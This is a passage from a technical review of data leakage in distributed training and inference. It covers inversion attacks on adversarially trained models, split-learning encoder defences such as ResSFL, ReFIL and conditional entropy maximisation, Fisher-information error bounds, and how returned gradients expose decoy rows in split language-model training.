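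Smith and colleagues then returned to the regression, testing it on 32 models from defences and training methods outside the original set. With the coefficients published by Torp and colleagues, its pseudo-R² was only 0.317. Refitting the coefficients, with the original attack and evaluator, raised it to 0.598. With refitted coefficients, stronger attacks alone gave 0.655, the robust evaluator alone gave 0.701, and both together gave 0.740, so the new measurements account for only part of the rise from 0.317.

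The best version still had a typical error of about 16 percentage points, too large for it to replace an attack when assessing a particular model. A quarter of the 32 models were adversarially trained, and their scores changed most with the evaluator, so they may account for much of the improvement. But the fit on the 16 models used to estimate the coefficients fell from 0.818 to 0.672.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the link arises because an attack can use more of a robust model's gradient. The attack is limited to the face-like images its generator can produce, and a robust model's gradients tend to point towards face-like changes, such as changes to the shape of the eyes or mouth. This explanation is plausible but has little support from their score for how well the gradients match the generator, which predicted leakage poorly (pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 models).

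### When mild adversarial training lowers leakage

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, found that the effect can change direction with the perturbation limit. Their attacker sees the class probabilities that the model outputs for each private image, but not the model's weights, and trains a separate network to turn those probabilities back into the image. This is closer to inverting a shared representation than the face attacks are, because each reconstruction corresponds to one private input.

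The private images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and the attacker trained on digits from 5 to 9. With a perturbation limit of 0.02, adversarial training made both an older attack and the new one less successful. Some reconstructions of a 1, for example, looked like a 7. With a limit of 0.3, leakage could exceed that of the ordinary model, and reconstructions of a 2 were closer to the originals than the ordinary model's were.

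A more robust target might hinder the new attack, which uses adversarial examples to find the parts of an image that matter most for classification. That wouldn't explain why the older attack, which doesn't use adversarial examples, also did worse at the lower limit. For the higher limit, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier overfits less and is therefore easier for the attacker to imitate, but they leave a full investigation to future work.

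In another test on the digits, they scored reconstructions with both an ordinary and an adversarially trained classifier:

| Perturbation limit | Attack | Ordinary evaluator | Robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Older | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| 0.02 | New | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 0.3 | Older | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.3 | New | 98.1% | 99.6% |

Both evaluators measured higher leakage at the larger limit, so the increase here doesn't depend on the choice of evaluator. Their results also differ far less than they do for faces.

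Leakage dips at mild perturbation limits, which challenges the claim that adversarial training always raises it. The evidence for this dip comes from small, simple images and an attacker who sees only a few probabilities, while Zhang and colleagues found that reconstruction from ImageNet gradients improved steadily as the limit rose. Mild adversarial training isn't a reliable privacy defence, since a classifier could still recognise most reconstructions even at a limit of 0.02.

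### What carries over to shared representations

The finding that robust representations are easier to invert should matter most where clients send activations directly, because a larger batch doesn't protect them. The AlexNet experiments support the finding for a fairly deep convolutional layer, but split learning often cuts the network much earlier. Ordinary activations may already be easy to invert at that point, so adversarial training might add little leakage.

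By making representations easier to invert, adversarial training could also strengthen any gradient attack that first recovers a representation and then inverts it. It might reduce the loss of picture quality that limited the cocktail party attack and *SPEAR* on VGG-16, though Zhang and colleagues tested only their own attack. It wouldn't help exact attacks on networks that begin with a fully connected layer, because those attacks need no inversion step.

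It is unclear whether AT-AT would protect shared gradients. Torp and colleagues leave this to future research because the two kinds of attack differ so much. AT-AT might make a recovered representation harder to turn into a picture, but the gradient would still contain that representation. The face experiments can't show how batch size affects the outcome, since the standard training recipe in both studies used batches of 128 throughout.

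Defences against leakage also need to be tested with adaptive attacks. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on auxiliary data to reconstruct private inputs from defended gradients. On both images and text, it broke existing defences, including gradient compression, which had seemed to prevent leakage with little loss of accuracy.

Measurements of leakage from shared representations could also depend on the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues relied on LPIPS and example pictures. LPIPS also uses a pretrained network, so it might score reconstructions from adversarially trained models inaccurately, as the standard face evaluator may have done.

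Their experiment also does not show how R(B) changes with B under adversarial training. Measuring this would require random batches with repeated labels, one attempt per batch, and the same images at every batch size. Testing several perturbation limits would show whether the dip that Zhou and colleagues found also occurs with gradients, and whether it persists in larger batches.

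## Training encoders to resist inversion of their activations

In split learning and split inference, the server receives a separate activation vector for every example, so a larger batch gives no protection. The encoder, meaning the layers that the client runs, has to provide it. Adversarial training tends to make an encoder's activations easier to invert, so several groups have instead trained encoders to make inversion harder. ResSFL, one of the best-tested of these defences, kept reconstructions poor in its original experiments, but a later attack on a retrained version reconstructed the inputs much more closely. Other researchers have found lower limits on reconstruction error that hold for many attacks at once, but these limits depend on added noise or on discarding information. They also mostly concern pixel error, which can be a poor measure of what a person would recognise.

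### How ResSFL trains against an inverter

*ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) defends split federated learning against inversion. In this setting, many clients train in parallel and the server averages their encoders at the start of each epoch (a full pass over the data). The attacker is a passive server that knows the encoder's weights. It runs its own images through the encoder, trains a decoder to turn the activations back into images, and uses that decoder on the clients' activations.

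ResSFL includes a simulated version of this attack in training. For each batch, the client:

1. keeps the encoder C fixed and trains a decoder D to rebuild the images, scored by SSIM
2. keeps D fixed and trains C, together with the server's layers S, to classify the images correctly while lowering D's score.

The objective is

min over C and S, max over D: E[ L(S(C(x)), y) + λ SSIM(D(C(x)), x) ]

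where L is the classification loss and λ sets how much resistance counts. If D never adapted, the encoder could lower the score by fooling one particular decoder without hiding much.

A strong simulated decoder requires too much computation for a phone. The largest one needs 76.2 million operations per image, compared with 21.5 million for the client's layers. Resistance also builds up slowly, so a server could keep the activations from the first few epochs and invert those.

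Li and colleagues avoid both problems by first having an "expert", such as one powerful client, train a resistant encoder on another dataset. The clients then fine-tune that encoder at a low learning rate against the weakest decoder, which they update only once every five steps.

The expert also adds a bottleneck. In the main experiments, the client runs the first two layers of VGG-11, which turn a picture into 128 channels of 8 by 8 numbers, or 8,192 in total. The bottleneck reduces these to 8 channels, or 512 numbers, fewer than the 3,072 in the original picture.

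### Accuracy and reconstruction error

The table shows results on CIFAR-100 with two clients. Higher mean squared error (MSE) means less leakage, and pixel values range from 0 to 1. The "distance correlation" defence penalises statistical dependence between inputs and activations.

| Defence | Accuracy | MSE, weakest decoder | MSE, best decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | – | 0.005 |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.1 | 58.4% | 0.016 | 0.011 |
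| Distance correlation | 62.1% | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Bottleneck alone | 63.4% | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| ResSFL | 67.5% | 0.072 | 0.050 |

ResSFL raised the reconstruction error tenfold, to 0.050, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. CIFAR-100 pixels have a variance of about 0.07, which is roughly the error from guessing the dataset's average colour for every pixel. At least in pixel terms, an error of 0.050 is not much better than that guess. Li and colleagues set a much less demanding target of 0.02.

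Distance correlation looks about as good as ResSFL's final result when the attacker uses the weakest decoder, but the best decoder reduces the attacker's error from 0.051 to 0.019. The comparison also somewhat favours ResSFL, because its encoder had already learned from CIFAR-10.

An encoder trained to resist inversion on one dataset doesn't always resist it on another. One trained on CIFAR-10 kept a reconstruction MSE of 0.045 on photographs of house numbers, with almost no loss of accuracy. But one trained on CIFAR-100 had an MSE of only 0.005 on CIFAR-10, and freezing the encoder raised it only to 0.006. On FaceScrub faces, the clients barely reached the target MSE, at 0.021, and accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.2%. A client therefore can't rely on the expert's test results and would have to attack the encoder on the client's own kind of data.

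Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, later trained their own version of ResSFL and attacked it, again using VGG-11 with an 8-channel bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues had measured a PSNR of 14.2 decibels and an SSIM of 0.547. Xia and colleagues' decoder reached 22.9 decibels and 0.866, and an attack based on an image generator produced close copies, at 27.0 decibels and 0.935. The model's accuracy was 66.9%, similar to the original's.

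The stronger attack probably explains only part of this gap. The new decoder had eight residual blocks, compared with six in the largest original one, and the attacker trained it on the clients' own training set. The retrained encoder may also have been less resistant than the original. On CIFAR-10, the same decoder left an error of 0.024 on held-out pictures, still above the original target. ResSFL can evidently work, but its effectiveness varies a great deal between training runs and datasets.

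### A limit from Fisher information

A defence tested only against particular decoders could fail against a new one. If the client adds noise, Fisher information gives a limit on how accurately an attacker can reconstruct the input, and this limit doesn't depend on the method of attack.

Suppose the private input is a single number x, and the client sends z = ax + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The server can estimate x as z/a. The error is the noise divided by a, so the mean squared error is σ²/a².

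To see whether another method could do better, consider how quickly the log-probability of the message changes with x:

s = a(z − ax)/σ²

Its mean square, a²/σ², is the Fisher information. An estimate x̂ is unbiased if its average over the noise equals x, whatever x is. When x rises by a small amount, the average estimate must then rise by the same amount, which means that E[(x̂ − x)s] = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[(x̂ − x)²] × E[s²] is at least 1, so

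E[(x̂ − x)²] ≥ σ²/a²

No unbiased attacker can beat the simple division.

For an image with d pixels, the slope becomes the Jacobian J, which shows how each activation responds to each pixel, and the Fisher information becomes the matrix I = JᵀJ/σ². The same reasoning gives an average error per pixel of at least Tr(I⁻¹)/d, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This bound is never less than d/Tr(I), which is much easier to compute. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, call Tr(I)/d the diagonal Fisher information leakage, or dFIL, so the average error per pixel is at least 1/dFIL.

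The proof assumes an unbiased attacker, whose average guess moves one for one with the input. An attacker who knows what images look like will pull the guess towards a typical image when the message is noisy, so the average guess moves less than the input does and the limit falls. If the attacker ignores the message and always guesses 0.5, the guess never moves and the limit is zero. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (2021), which applied the idea to trained models, had already warned that the assumption of an unbiased attacker may fail when the attacker has other information.

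### What a smaller slope costs

Let σ = 0.1, and suppose x is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. An attacker who knows this distribution can achieve a mean squared error of 1/(a²/σ² + 1/0.2²). Suppose the server's task is to tell an input of 0.3 from an input of 0.7.

| Slope a | Limit for unbiased attackers | Best error with knowledge of x's distribution | Mistakes on the task |
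|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.038 | 42.1% |

Shrinking a from 1 to 0.1 raises the unbiased limit a hundredfold, to 1. The informed attacker's error rises less than fivefold, because guessing 0.5 already gives an error of 0.04. Relying on the unbiased limit alone would therefore greatly overestimate the protection.

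Only the ratio of a to σ matters. Without noise, the server can recover x exactly by dividing by the slope, however small it is. With noise, multiplying the message afterwards doesn't restore the accuracy, because that multiplies the noise too.

Here every reduction in a lowers accuracy, because the task depends on the same number that the client wants to hide. If the client instead encodes two numbers and the task depends only on the first, the client can keep the first number's slope at 1 and shrink the second's to 0.1. The server still makes mistakes 2.3% of the time but learns almost nothing about the second number. A good encoder has to find directions it can shrink without losing accuracy in real images, where private and useful details overlap.

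Repetition weakens the limit because independent messages about the same input add their Fisher information. For example, 100 noisy copies at a slope of 0.1 reveal as much as one copy at a slope of 1. Split learning sends each input again in every epoch, whereas split inference may send it only once.

### ReFIL

Maeng and colleagues turned the measure into a defence for split inference called ReFIL. The client chooses the dFIL it wants and adds Gaussian noise with

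σ = √( Tr(JᵀJ) / (d × dFIL) )

A sensitive encoder therefore needs more noise. To reduce the noise needed, they add a compression layer to the encoder and an extra training loss, Tr(JᵀJ)/(zᵀz), which lowers the activations' sensitivity to the pixels relative to the activations' size. They note that this loss resembles a penalty other researchers use for adversarial robustness, so the two kinds of robustness can share a training method.

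The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with a ResNet-18, which reaches 93.1% undefended. A higher 1/dFIL means more protection.

| Split point | 1/dFIL | Noise alone | With compression and the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 1 | 10.3% | 24.3% |
| After block 4 | 1 | 58.8% | 92.0% |
| After block 4 | 10 | 17.8% | 86.9% |
| After block 4 | 100 | 11.5% | 47.7% |
| After block 6 | 10 | 91.3% | 90.2% |
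| After block 6 | 100 | 70.9% | 84.5% |

The training changes made a large difference at block 4. After the first convolution, none of them helped much, since guessing would already be right 10% of the time. At block 6, compression alone gave the best results at both levels, and the extra loss slightly lowered accuracy.

The limit held in tests with a simple unbiased attack on handwritten digits. Maeng and colleagues also ran a biased attack on the CIFAR-10 models, using a penalty that favours smooth images. At a 1/dFIL of 10, this attack recovered nothing recognisable at any split point. At lower values, the result depended on the split point.

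The one-number example helps explain why 1/dFIL might need to be 10. The pixels had been rescaled to a variance of 1. If they were Gaussian and the encoder preserved every direction equally, a 1/dFIL of 1 would still let an informed attacker halve the error of a blind guess. At 10, the attacker could reduce it by only 9%. At block 4, that protection lowers accuracy by about six percentage points.

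### Limits that cover informed attackers

*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) extended the limit to arbitrary attackers by adding a term for what they know beforehand. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, then tightened it. Let S measure how sharply the distribution of images constrains each direction in pixel space. The older and newer limits on the error per pixel are

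d / (Tr(E[I]) + Tr(S))  and  Tr( (E[I] + S)⁻¹ ) / d

The older formula adds up the information in all directions before inverting it, so one well-preserved direction can hide that the encoder has almost erased another. In the example with slopes of 1 and 0.1, the older formula gives 0.013, while the newer one gives 0.023, which is exactly the error of the best attacker.

The newer approach also works without noise, but only for directions that the encoder discards for every input. It is unclear whether that helps ResSFL. Its bottleneck has 512 numbers, so for each picture at least 2,560 of the 3,072 input directions have, to a first approximation, no effect on the message. But if those directions differ from picture to picture, the noise-free limit can still be zero.

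Hwang and colleagues tested their lower limits on attack error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and no attack had an error below them. The limits were close to the attacks' errors for simple linear encoders but much looser for deep, trained ones. The researchers suggest that either the formula misses some of the difficulty that depth adds or their attacks were too weak on deep encoders.

They also derived a bound on LPIPS, apparently the first that works, but it was even looser and hardly changed as the encoder discarded more information.

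Computing these numbers for a real network involves approximations, so they don't provide a strict guarantee. Hwang and colleagues use an image generator to estimate S, and they treat directions with very weak signals as if the encoder had discarded them. Without noise, an attacker could in principle amplify those signals.

Hwang and colleagues cite a proof by Carlini and colleagues that an encoding can't both make individual inputs strongly indistinguishable and remain useful, which is a reason for the client not to use differential privacy for the activations. Preventing accurate reconstruction is a weaker goal, so it may be achievable.

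### Conditional entropy

Xia and colleagues use a different measure, the conditional entropy H(x|z), which is how uncertain the input remains once the attacker has seen the activations. They prove that the lowest achievable error per pixel, ξ, satisfies

ξ ≥ (1/2πe) exp( 2H(x|z)/d )

The best possible attacker guesses the average of all inputs that fit the activations, weighted by their probability, so the remaining error is the remaining variance. A Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so high remaining entropy means that the variance, and therefore the error, must be high. This bound also applies to biased attackers. In the one-number example with a slope of 1, the bound is 0.008, which is exactly the informed attacker's error.

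Nobody can compute H(x|z) directly for a large network, so Xia and colleagues replace it with a lower bound that training can raise. They add Gaussian noise with covariance Σₚ to the activations and group the activations into clusters, where cluster i holds a share πᵢ of them and has covariance Σᵢ. Then

H(x|z) ≥ H(x) − Σ πᵢ [ −log πᵢ + ½ log( |Σᵢ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ| ) ]

where the outer Σ adds over the clusters and the bars are determinants, which measure the volume of each cluster. The client can't change H(x), the entropy of the images themselves, so it trains the encoder to make the sum small. This squeezes each cluster until the noise covers the differences within it. The centres of the clusters can stay far apart, so the server can still tell cats from dogs while losing what distinguishes one cat from another.

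The training program fits three clusters per class at the start of each epoch and updates them with every batch. It adds the sum to the loss of whichever defence is already in use. Xia and colleagues call this method conditional entropy maximisation (CEM).

The table shows results with VGG-11, split after two convolutional layers. Each cell gives the value without CEM, then with it. The errors come from a trained decoder on held-out images. The last defence combines noise with training against a simulated inverter.

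| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 MSE | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 90.9%, 90.7% | 0.0041, 0.0058 | 85.1%, 85.0% | 0.0025, 0.0035 |
| ResSFL | 89.7%, 90.1% | 0.0240, 0.0251 | 79.6%, 79.5% | 0.0112, 0.0148 |
| Noise with distance correlation | 87.2%, 87.1% | 0.0159, 0.0174 | 82.1%, 82.0% | 0.0052, 0.0075 |
| Noise with simulated inverter | 87.8%, 87.6% | 0.0336, 0.0355 | 80.1%, 80.3% | 0.0155, 0.0211 |

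CEM raised the error in every case with almost no loss of accuracy. Across the seven defences tested, the error on held-out images rose by an average of 12.9% on CIFAR-10, 17.7% on TinyImageNet, 40.1% on FaceScrub and 44.8% on CIFAR-100. The increases were largest where protection was weak to begin with. On FaceScrub, average SSIM fell only from 0.794 to 0.752, so many faces probably remained recognisable.

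Xia and colleagues couldn't calculate H(x), so the theorem doesn't give a guaranteed error for any of these models. They substituted a fixed value for H(x) and used the result only to compare models. The true H(x) may be very low, because natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and the guaranteed error would then be close to zero.

*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2026) similarly removes redundant information before adding calibrated noise, and reports a better balance between privacy and accuracy than existing defences.

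### FIA-Flow and defended encoders

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025; later presented at CVPR 2026) describes FIA-Flow, an attack that needs neither the encoder's weights nor its architecture. The attacker collects images paired with their activations, for example by running public images through the client's app. A first network learns to translate activations into the compressed code of a pretrained image autoencoder. A second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, moves that code in a single step towards the codes of natural images, and the autoencoder then decodes the result into an image.

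Ren and colleagues tested it on two defences. One adds Laplace noise and penalises distance correlation, and the other, DISCO, suppresses parts of the activations. They split ResNet-50 after the first of its four stages and used 4,096 pairs for training. Recognition is the share of 1,000 reconstructed ImageNet pictures that a separate classifier assigned the original's correct label.

| Defence | PSNR, FIA-Flow | Recognition, FIA-Flow | Recognition, best older attack |
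|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 dB | 71.3% | 65.2% |
| Noise with distance correlation | 27.7 dB | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| DISCO | 26.8 dB | 59.0% | 43.7% |

Both defences reduced recognition by only about 10 percentage points. Ren and colleagues don't give the defended models' own accuracy, so a client might have been able to choose stronger settings. They also didn't attack ResSFL, ReFIL or CEM. Training against a simulated inverter did better than noise with distance correlation in Xia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so it might also hold up better against FIA-Flow, but nobody seems to have tested this.

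Noise alone did little at this split. According to the supplement to *What Your Features Reveal* (2026), Gaussian noise lowered recognition only from 71.3% to 70.6% at a variance of 0.1, and to 59.3% at a variance of 0.3. The attack was not trained on noisy activations, so an attacker who retrained it on them would probably do better.

FIA-Flow also exposes a weakness in judging defences by pixel error. At the deepest split, the first network alone produced blurry images with a PSNR of 20.4 decibels and a recognition rate of 4.4%. Adding the second network barely changed PSNR, at 20.3 decibels, but raised recognition to 36.8%. The two attacks would therefore appear almost equally harmful under a limit on mean squared error. Some of the added detail may be invented, but the generator could hardly have produced the right kind of object so often without information from the activations.

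The results here also depend on the judge. Ren and colleagues used vision-language models to judge whether each reconstruction showed the same main objects as the original. At that split, 18.0% of the pictures counted as matches with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 66.2% with Qwen2-VL.

*CapRecover* (Xiu and Zhang, 2025) recovers labels or captions directly from the activations, so an attacker may not need to reconstruct the image. An encoder can't fully prevent this if the server needs the same information for its task.

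### Where to split the network

A later split generally gives more protection for the same accuracy, but the client must do more of the computation. With ResSFL on VGG-11, splitting after one layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 percentage points, while splitting after two or three reduced it by one point or less. The client's computation rose from 2.1 million operations per image with one layer to 41.6 million with three. On ResNet-20, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 65.6% as the split moved from the second layer to the fourth. ReFIL showed the same pattern.

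Without a defence, splitting ResNet-50 at a deeper layer gave little protection against FIA-Flow until the last stage. FIA-Flow's recognition was 71.3% in the first stage, 71.0% in the second, 69.8% in the third and 36.8% in the last. A client would have to run nearly the whole network to benefit, which defeats the purpose of splitting it. *BettiSplit* (July 2026) is about choosing the split layer.

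*Guarding the Middle* (2026) addresses U-shaped federated split learning, where the labels stay with the clients but the server still receives intermediate activations.

### Batch size and the number of collected activations

The experiments on ResSFL, ReFIL, CEM and FIA-Flow didn't vary the client's batch size. Li and colleagues varied the number of clients instead. Increasing it from 2 to 100 lowered ResSFL's error only from 0.050 to 0.046.

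In theory, R(B) should be flat. Without batch normalisation, the Jacobian for a whole batch consists of separate blocks, one per image, so the Fisher limit for each image does not depend on batch size.

Batch size could still matter indirectly, when the defence is trained. CEM on CIFAR-10 uses 30 clusters, so a batch of 128 adds only about four activations to each, which is very few for estimating a covariance. Smaller batches might therefore produce a less resistant encoder.

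Ren and colleagues did vary the number of pairs the attacker collects, which is a separate quantity. The table shows results at the deepest split of ResNet-50.

| Pairs collected | PSNR | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 19.0 dB | 27.7% |
| 256 | 19.5 dB | 31.1% |
| 1,024 | 20.0 dB | 27.7% |
| 4,096 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% |

With a thirty-second of the data, the attack kept three-quarters of its recognition rate. A client that processes 64 images at a time sends 4,096 activations in 64 batches, but the server can't use these as image-activation pairs because it doesn't have the matching images. A server that knows the encoder can make as many pairs as it likes from public images, whatever batch size the clients use. Limiting how often outsiders can query the encoder would slow an attacker who doesn't know it, but the limit would have to be strict to prevent just 128 queries.

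Batch size matters again when the server doesn't receive the activations and has to reconstruct them from gradients. In *Split Without a Leak* (2023), the client hides its activations but returns gradients for the last layer. The server sets the batch size to five, the number of classes, which makes one of the gradient matrices square and lets the server solve for the activations. The reconstruction closely resembled the originals. With more examples than classes, the equations would have too many unknowns for the server to solve, so a larger batch would help the client here, as long as the server doesn't choose the batch size.

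## Decoy rows and returned gradients in split language models

A client that trains a language model jointly with a server can hide its real activations among decoys. In one such system from 2026, the server could use the gradients that the client sent back to identify exactly which activations were real. The system had passed its privacy test because the test covered only the activations. The gradients revealed little about the words, and clipping and noise removed the pattern that identified the real activations, with only a small downside. A later review of the same research programme found other faulty tests, including one that had compared activations with the wrong words.

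### What crosses the boundary

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so its training labels are the text itself, shifted by one place. A client that sent the labels to the server would be sending its text. Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Mirage*, describe the usual solution, a U-shaped split in which the client keeps the first and last layers. Each training step then has four messages:

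1. The client sends the activations from its first layers.
2. The server runs the middle layers and returns their output.
3. The client runs the last layers, computes the loss and sends back the gradient with respect to the server's output.
4. The server updates its layers and returns the gradient that the client's first layers need.

The gradient in the third message has a separate row for every token of every text. Averaging the loss over the batch only divides all the rows by the same number, which the server knows. A larger batch therefore doesn't mix the texts together the way it does in a gradient for a layer's weights.

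Each gradient row also contains information about the next token. Suppose the client's last part is a single output layer that scores each token by the dot product of its embedding with the activation. The gradient row is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the embedding of the true next token. The negative of this row therefore tends to point towards the true token's embedding. If the client has more layers, the server can use its own copy of the pretrained layers to search for labels that reproduce the gradient. Miao and colleagues point out that this is easier than ordinary gradient matching, because the server already has the activations and only needs to find the labels.

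### Hiding 32 rows among 80

*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) studies a system built around Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The client compresses each token's activation from 1,024 numbers to 64, clips it, adds noise, and applies a fresh random rotation and shuffle. It then mixes 32 real rows with 48 decoys, which are activations from earlier training data. The server trains a stand-in of only about 100 parameters for the middle layers.

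The decoy rows make a batch of 32 look like a batch of 80, but the server still receives each real row separately, without averaging. The decoys hide only which rows belong to the current text. They come from the client's own data, so a server that could invert a decoy would learn private text from it too.

The returned gradient shows the server which 32 of the 80 rows are real, out of about 2 × 10²² possible choices. The client discards the server's outputs for the decoys before computing the loss, so those outputs don't affect the loss and their gradients are exactly zero. If three gradient rows are (0.02, −0.01), (0, 0) and (−0.03, 0.01), the server can tell, without training anything, that the second belongs to a decoy.

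Politis and Pappas inspected 4,096 frames (messages of 80 rows) in each of nine runs with different random seeds. The zeros were enough to identify every real row in all of these frames, at every depth and compression width tested.

### How much the server learns about the words

A server that can tell which rows are real may still be unable to identify their tokens. Politis and Pappas tested this by training probes to name the token behind each row. Always guessing the most frequent token is right 5% to 6% of the time, and probes that used the gradients beat this by 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points, or about one extra token per hundred. The probes recovered no rare tokens, and the experiments don't show that a server could rebuild a sentence.

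Much of this gain doesn't depend on the gradients' contents. A probe given only the activations, with the real rows already identified, gained 0.50 to 0.87 points. The gradients added less than 0.2 points to this in five of the six exploratory runs, but 0.36 and 0.63 points in two of the three replication runs, so their contribution may not always be negligible.

The main configuration also damaged the model too much to be worth using, raising the loss on held-out text by 0.92 nats against a limit of 0.35. Politis and Pappas repeated the test on a usable configuration that delegates four layers instead of 11, with three runs on each of two datasets. They set a limit of one percentage point on the upper confidence bound of the probe's gain. The activations alone passed in all six runs, but activations and gradients together failed in all six, with bounds of 1.4 to 2.2 points.

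### The clipping-and-noise repair

To remove the zeros, the client clips each gradient row to a maximum length of 0.01 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 35% of that limit to every row, including the decoys'. In three further runs of the four-layer configuration, zeros no longer distinguished decoy rows from real ones in any of the 1,024 frames inspected per run, and the probes did no better than guessing. Held-out loss rose by about 0.01 nats, which raises perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by about 1%.

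The repair defeats the search for zeros, but a server could still compare row lengths. If every real row reaches the length limit and the noise applies separately to each of its 64 entries, real rows will still be slightly longer than decoys on average. In a random pair of one real row and one decoy, the real row would then be longer about two times in three. Politis and Pappas also did not test attacks that combine many training steps, and noise this weak gives no useful differential privacy guarantee.

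### Gradients from an unprotected model

In an unprotected model, the activations alone reveal most of the text. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split GPT-2 after the sixth of its 12 layers. Their attacker watches the traffic and has the public weights of the first six layers, but not the server's layers or the labels. It lists likely candidate tokens for each activation, then keeps the candidates whose recomputed activations best match the observed ones. When it also sees the gradients the server returns, it takes half of its candidates from them.

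The returned gradients raised the share of tokens the attacker recovered from 94.20% to 97.38%, and the share of 32-token documents rebuilt exactly from 13.71% to 37.77%. A document counts only if every token is right, so a small gain per token can produce a much larger gain in whole documents. If token errors were independent, those token rates would give about 15% and 43% of documents rebuilt exactly. Gradients from a different document didn't help the attacker.

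Politis and Pappas also tested secret mixup, which blends each activation with a decoy in a ratio of three to one. Every row then has a non-zero gradient, so the server can't identify decoys by their zero gradients. The attacker rebuilt at most 1.48% of documents exactly but still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens, including about 95% of the numbers, so counting only exact copies would greatly overstate the protection. The defence also raised perplexity by 27% to 32%.

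### Five verdicts on a privacy claim

In November 2026, the same two researchers re-examined four of their programme's experiments and two related security claims. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives each claim one of five verdicts:

- **Breach:** a working probe found leakage above the limit.
- **Non-detection:** a working probe stayed within the limit, though a stronger attack might not.
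- **Undetermined:** the necessary probes were missing or failed their checks.
- **Invalid:** an error meant that the score measured something else.
- **Out of scope:** the claim went beyond the experiment, as when a test of activations alone served as evidence about a server that also sees gradients.

A probe qualifies if it detects leakage in a positive control and almost none when the labels are shuffled. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, apply a related rule that a defence can pass only if the same family of attack has detected leakage when the defence is absent.

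One of the four experiments covered 19 configurations, with four seeds each. It required 24 probes, but only four qualified, all of which tested whether input bytes could be recovered from gradients. These four detected breaches in 13 configurations. Those findings remain valid even though the other 20 probes did not qualify, but no configuration can be declared private without the full set. Privacy in the other six configurations was therefore undetermined, and all six failed because they harmed the model's predictions, gained too little from the server's layers, or both.

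A follow-up pilot tested seven redesigned defences with three seeds each. In all seven, qualified probes predicted the class of the next byte with an advantage of 0.097 to 0.112 over their shuffled controls, above the limit of 0.02. Despite this measured leakage, the overall verdict for three of the defences was "undetermined", because another probe had narrowly failed its shuffled-label check in some runs.

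All the decoy and probe results come from one research programme, whose experiments share code and data. Politis and Pappas chose the cases after seeing the outcomes, so the figure of 13 out of 19 can't be used to estimate how often split models leak in general.

### The off-by-one error

Another experiment in the programme, which appeared to show that a trained boundary resisted reconstruction, scored each activation against the following token instead of its own. In "The patient has asthma", for example, the answer marked correct for the activation of "patient" would have been "has", so an attacker who recovered "patient" would have scored zero on that token.

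The score measured how well the activations predict the next token, so it is not valid evidence of protection. Nobody had measured how much the activations reveal about the current token. A positive control could easily fail to expose this mistake, because unprotected activations help predict the next token, so the probe would respond to them.

The same review found that loss alone can understate how much a defence harms a model. In one trained model, held-out loss rose by only 0.034 nats, within the limit, but the share of answer tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 34.8% to 18.2%. The gradient repair raised loss by 0.01 nats, which likewise doesn't rule out a larger effect on the model's answers.

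### Why a near-zero lower bound certifies nothing

Mutual information measures how much a message Z reveals about the private text X. It is zero only if Z reveals nothing. Researchers can't compute it directly for a large network, so some use Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), which trains a second network, the critic T, and calculates

L = E[T(X, Z)] − log E[exp T(X′, Z)] ≤ MI(X, Z)

The first average pairs each message with its own text, and the second pairs it with an unrelated text X′. In theory, a large L proves that at least that much information leaks. A small L could mean that little information leaks or that the critic is bad at detecting leakage.

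In an extreme example from Politis and Pappas, the client sends one of 256 equally likely symbols without protection, so the message reveals all 8 bits. A critic that always outputs 0 still gives L = 0 − log 1 = 0. In practice too, one configuration of the decoy system had a MINE reading of about minus a millionth of a nat, even though a probe beat guessing by 0.758 percentage points. Certifying low leakage requires an upper bound on mutual information, the type of bound Xia and colleagues used for image encoders.

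### The Perturbation Amplification Factor

In split inference the client sends no gradients, so the activations are the main risk. Fan and colleagues, whose attack in *What Does the Server See?* recovered nearly all the tokens in patients' questions, also tried to identify which layers make this so easy. An attacker never matches the observed activations perfectly. Their Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) is meant to show how much a small error at a layer's output grows when the attacker works back to its input, so a high PAF should mean that the layer resists inversion. They define it as

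PAF = E[ Σᵢ ‖J‖ |cos θᵢ| / √(σᵢ + 1) ]

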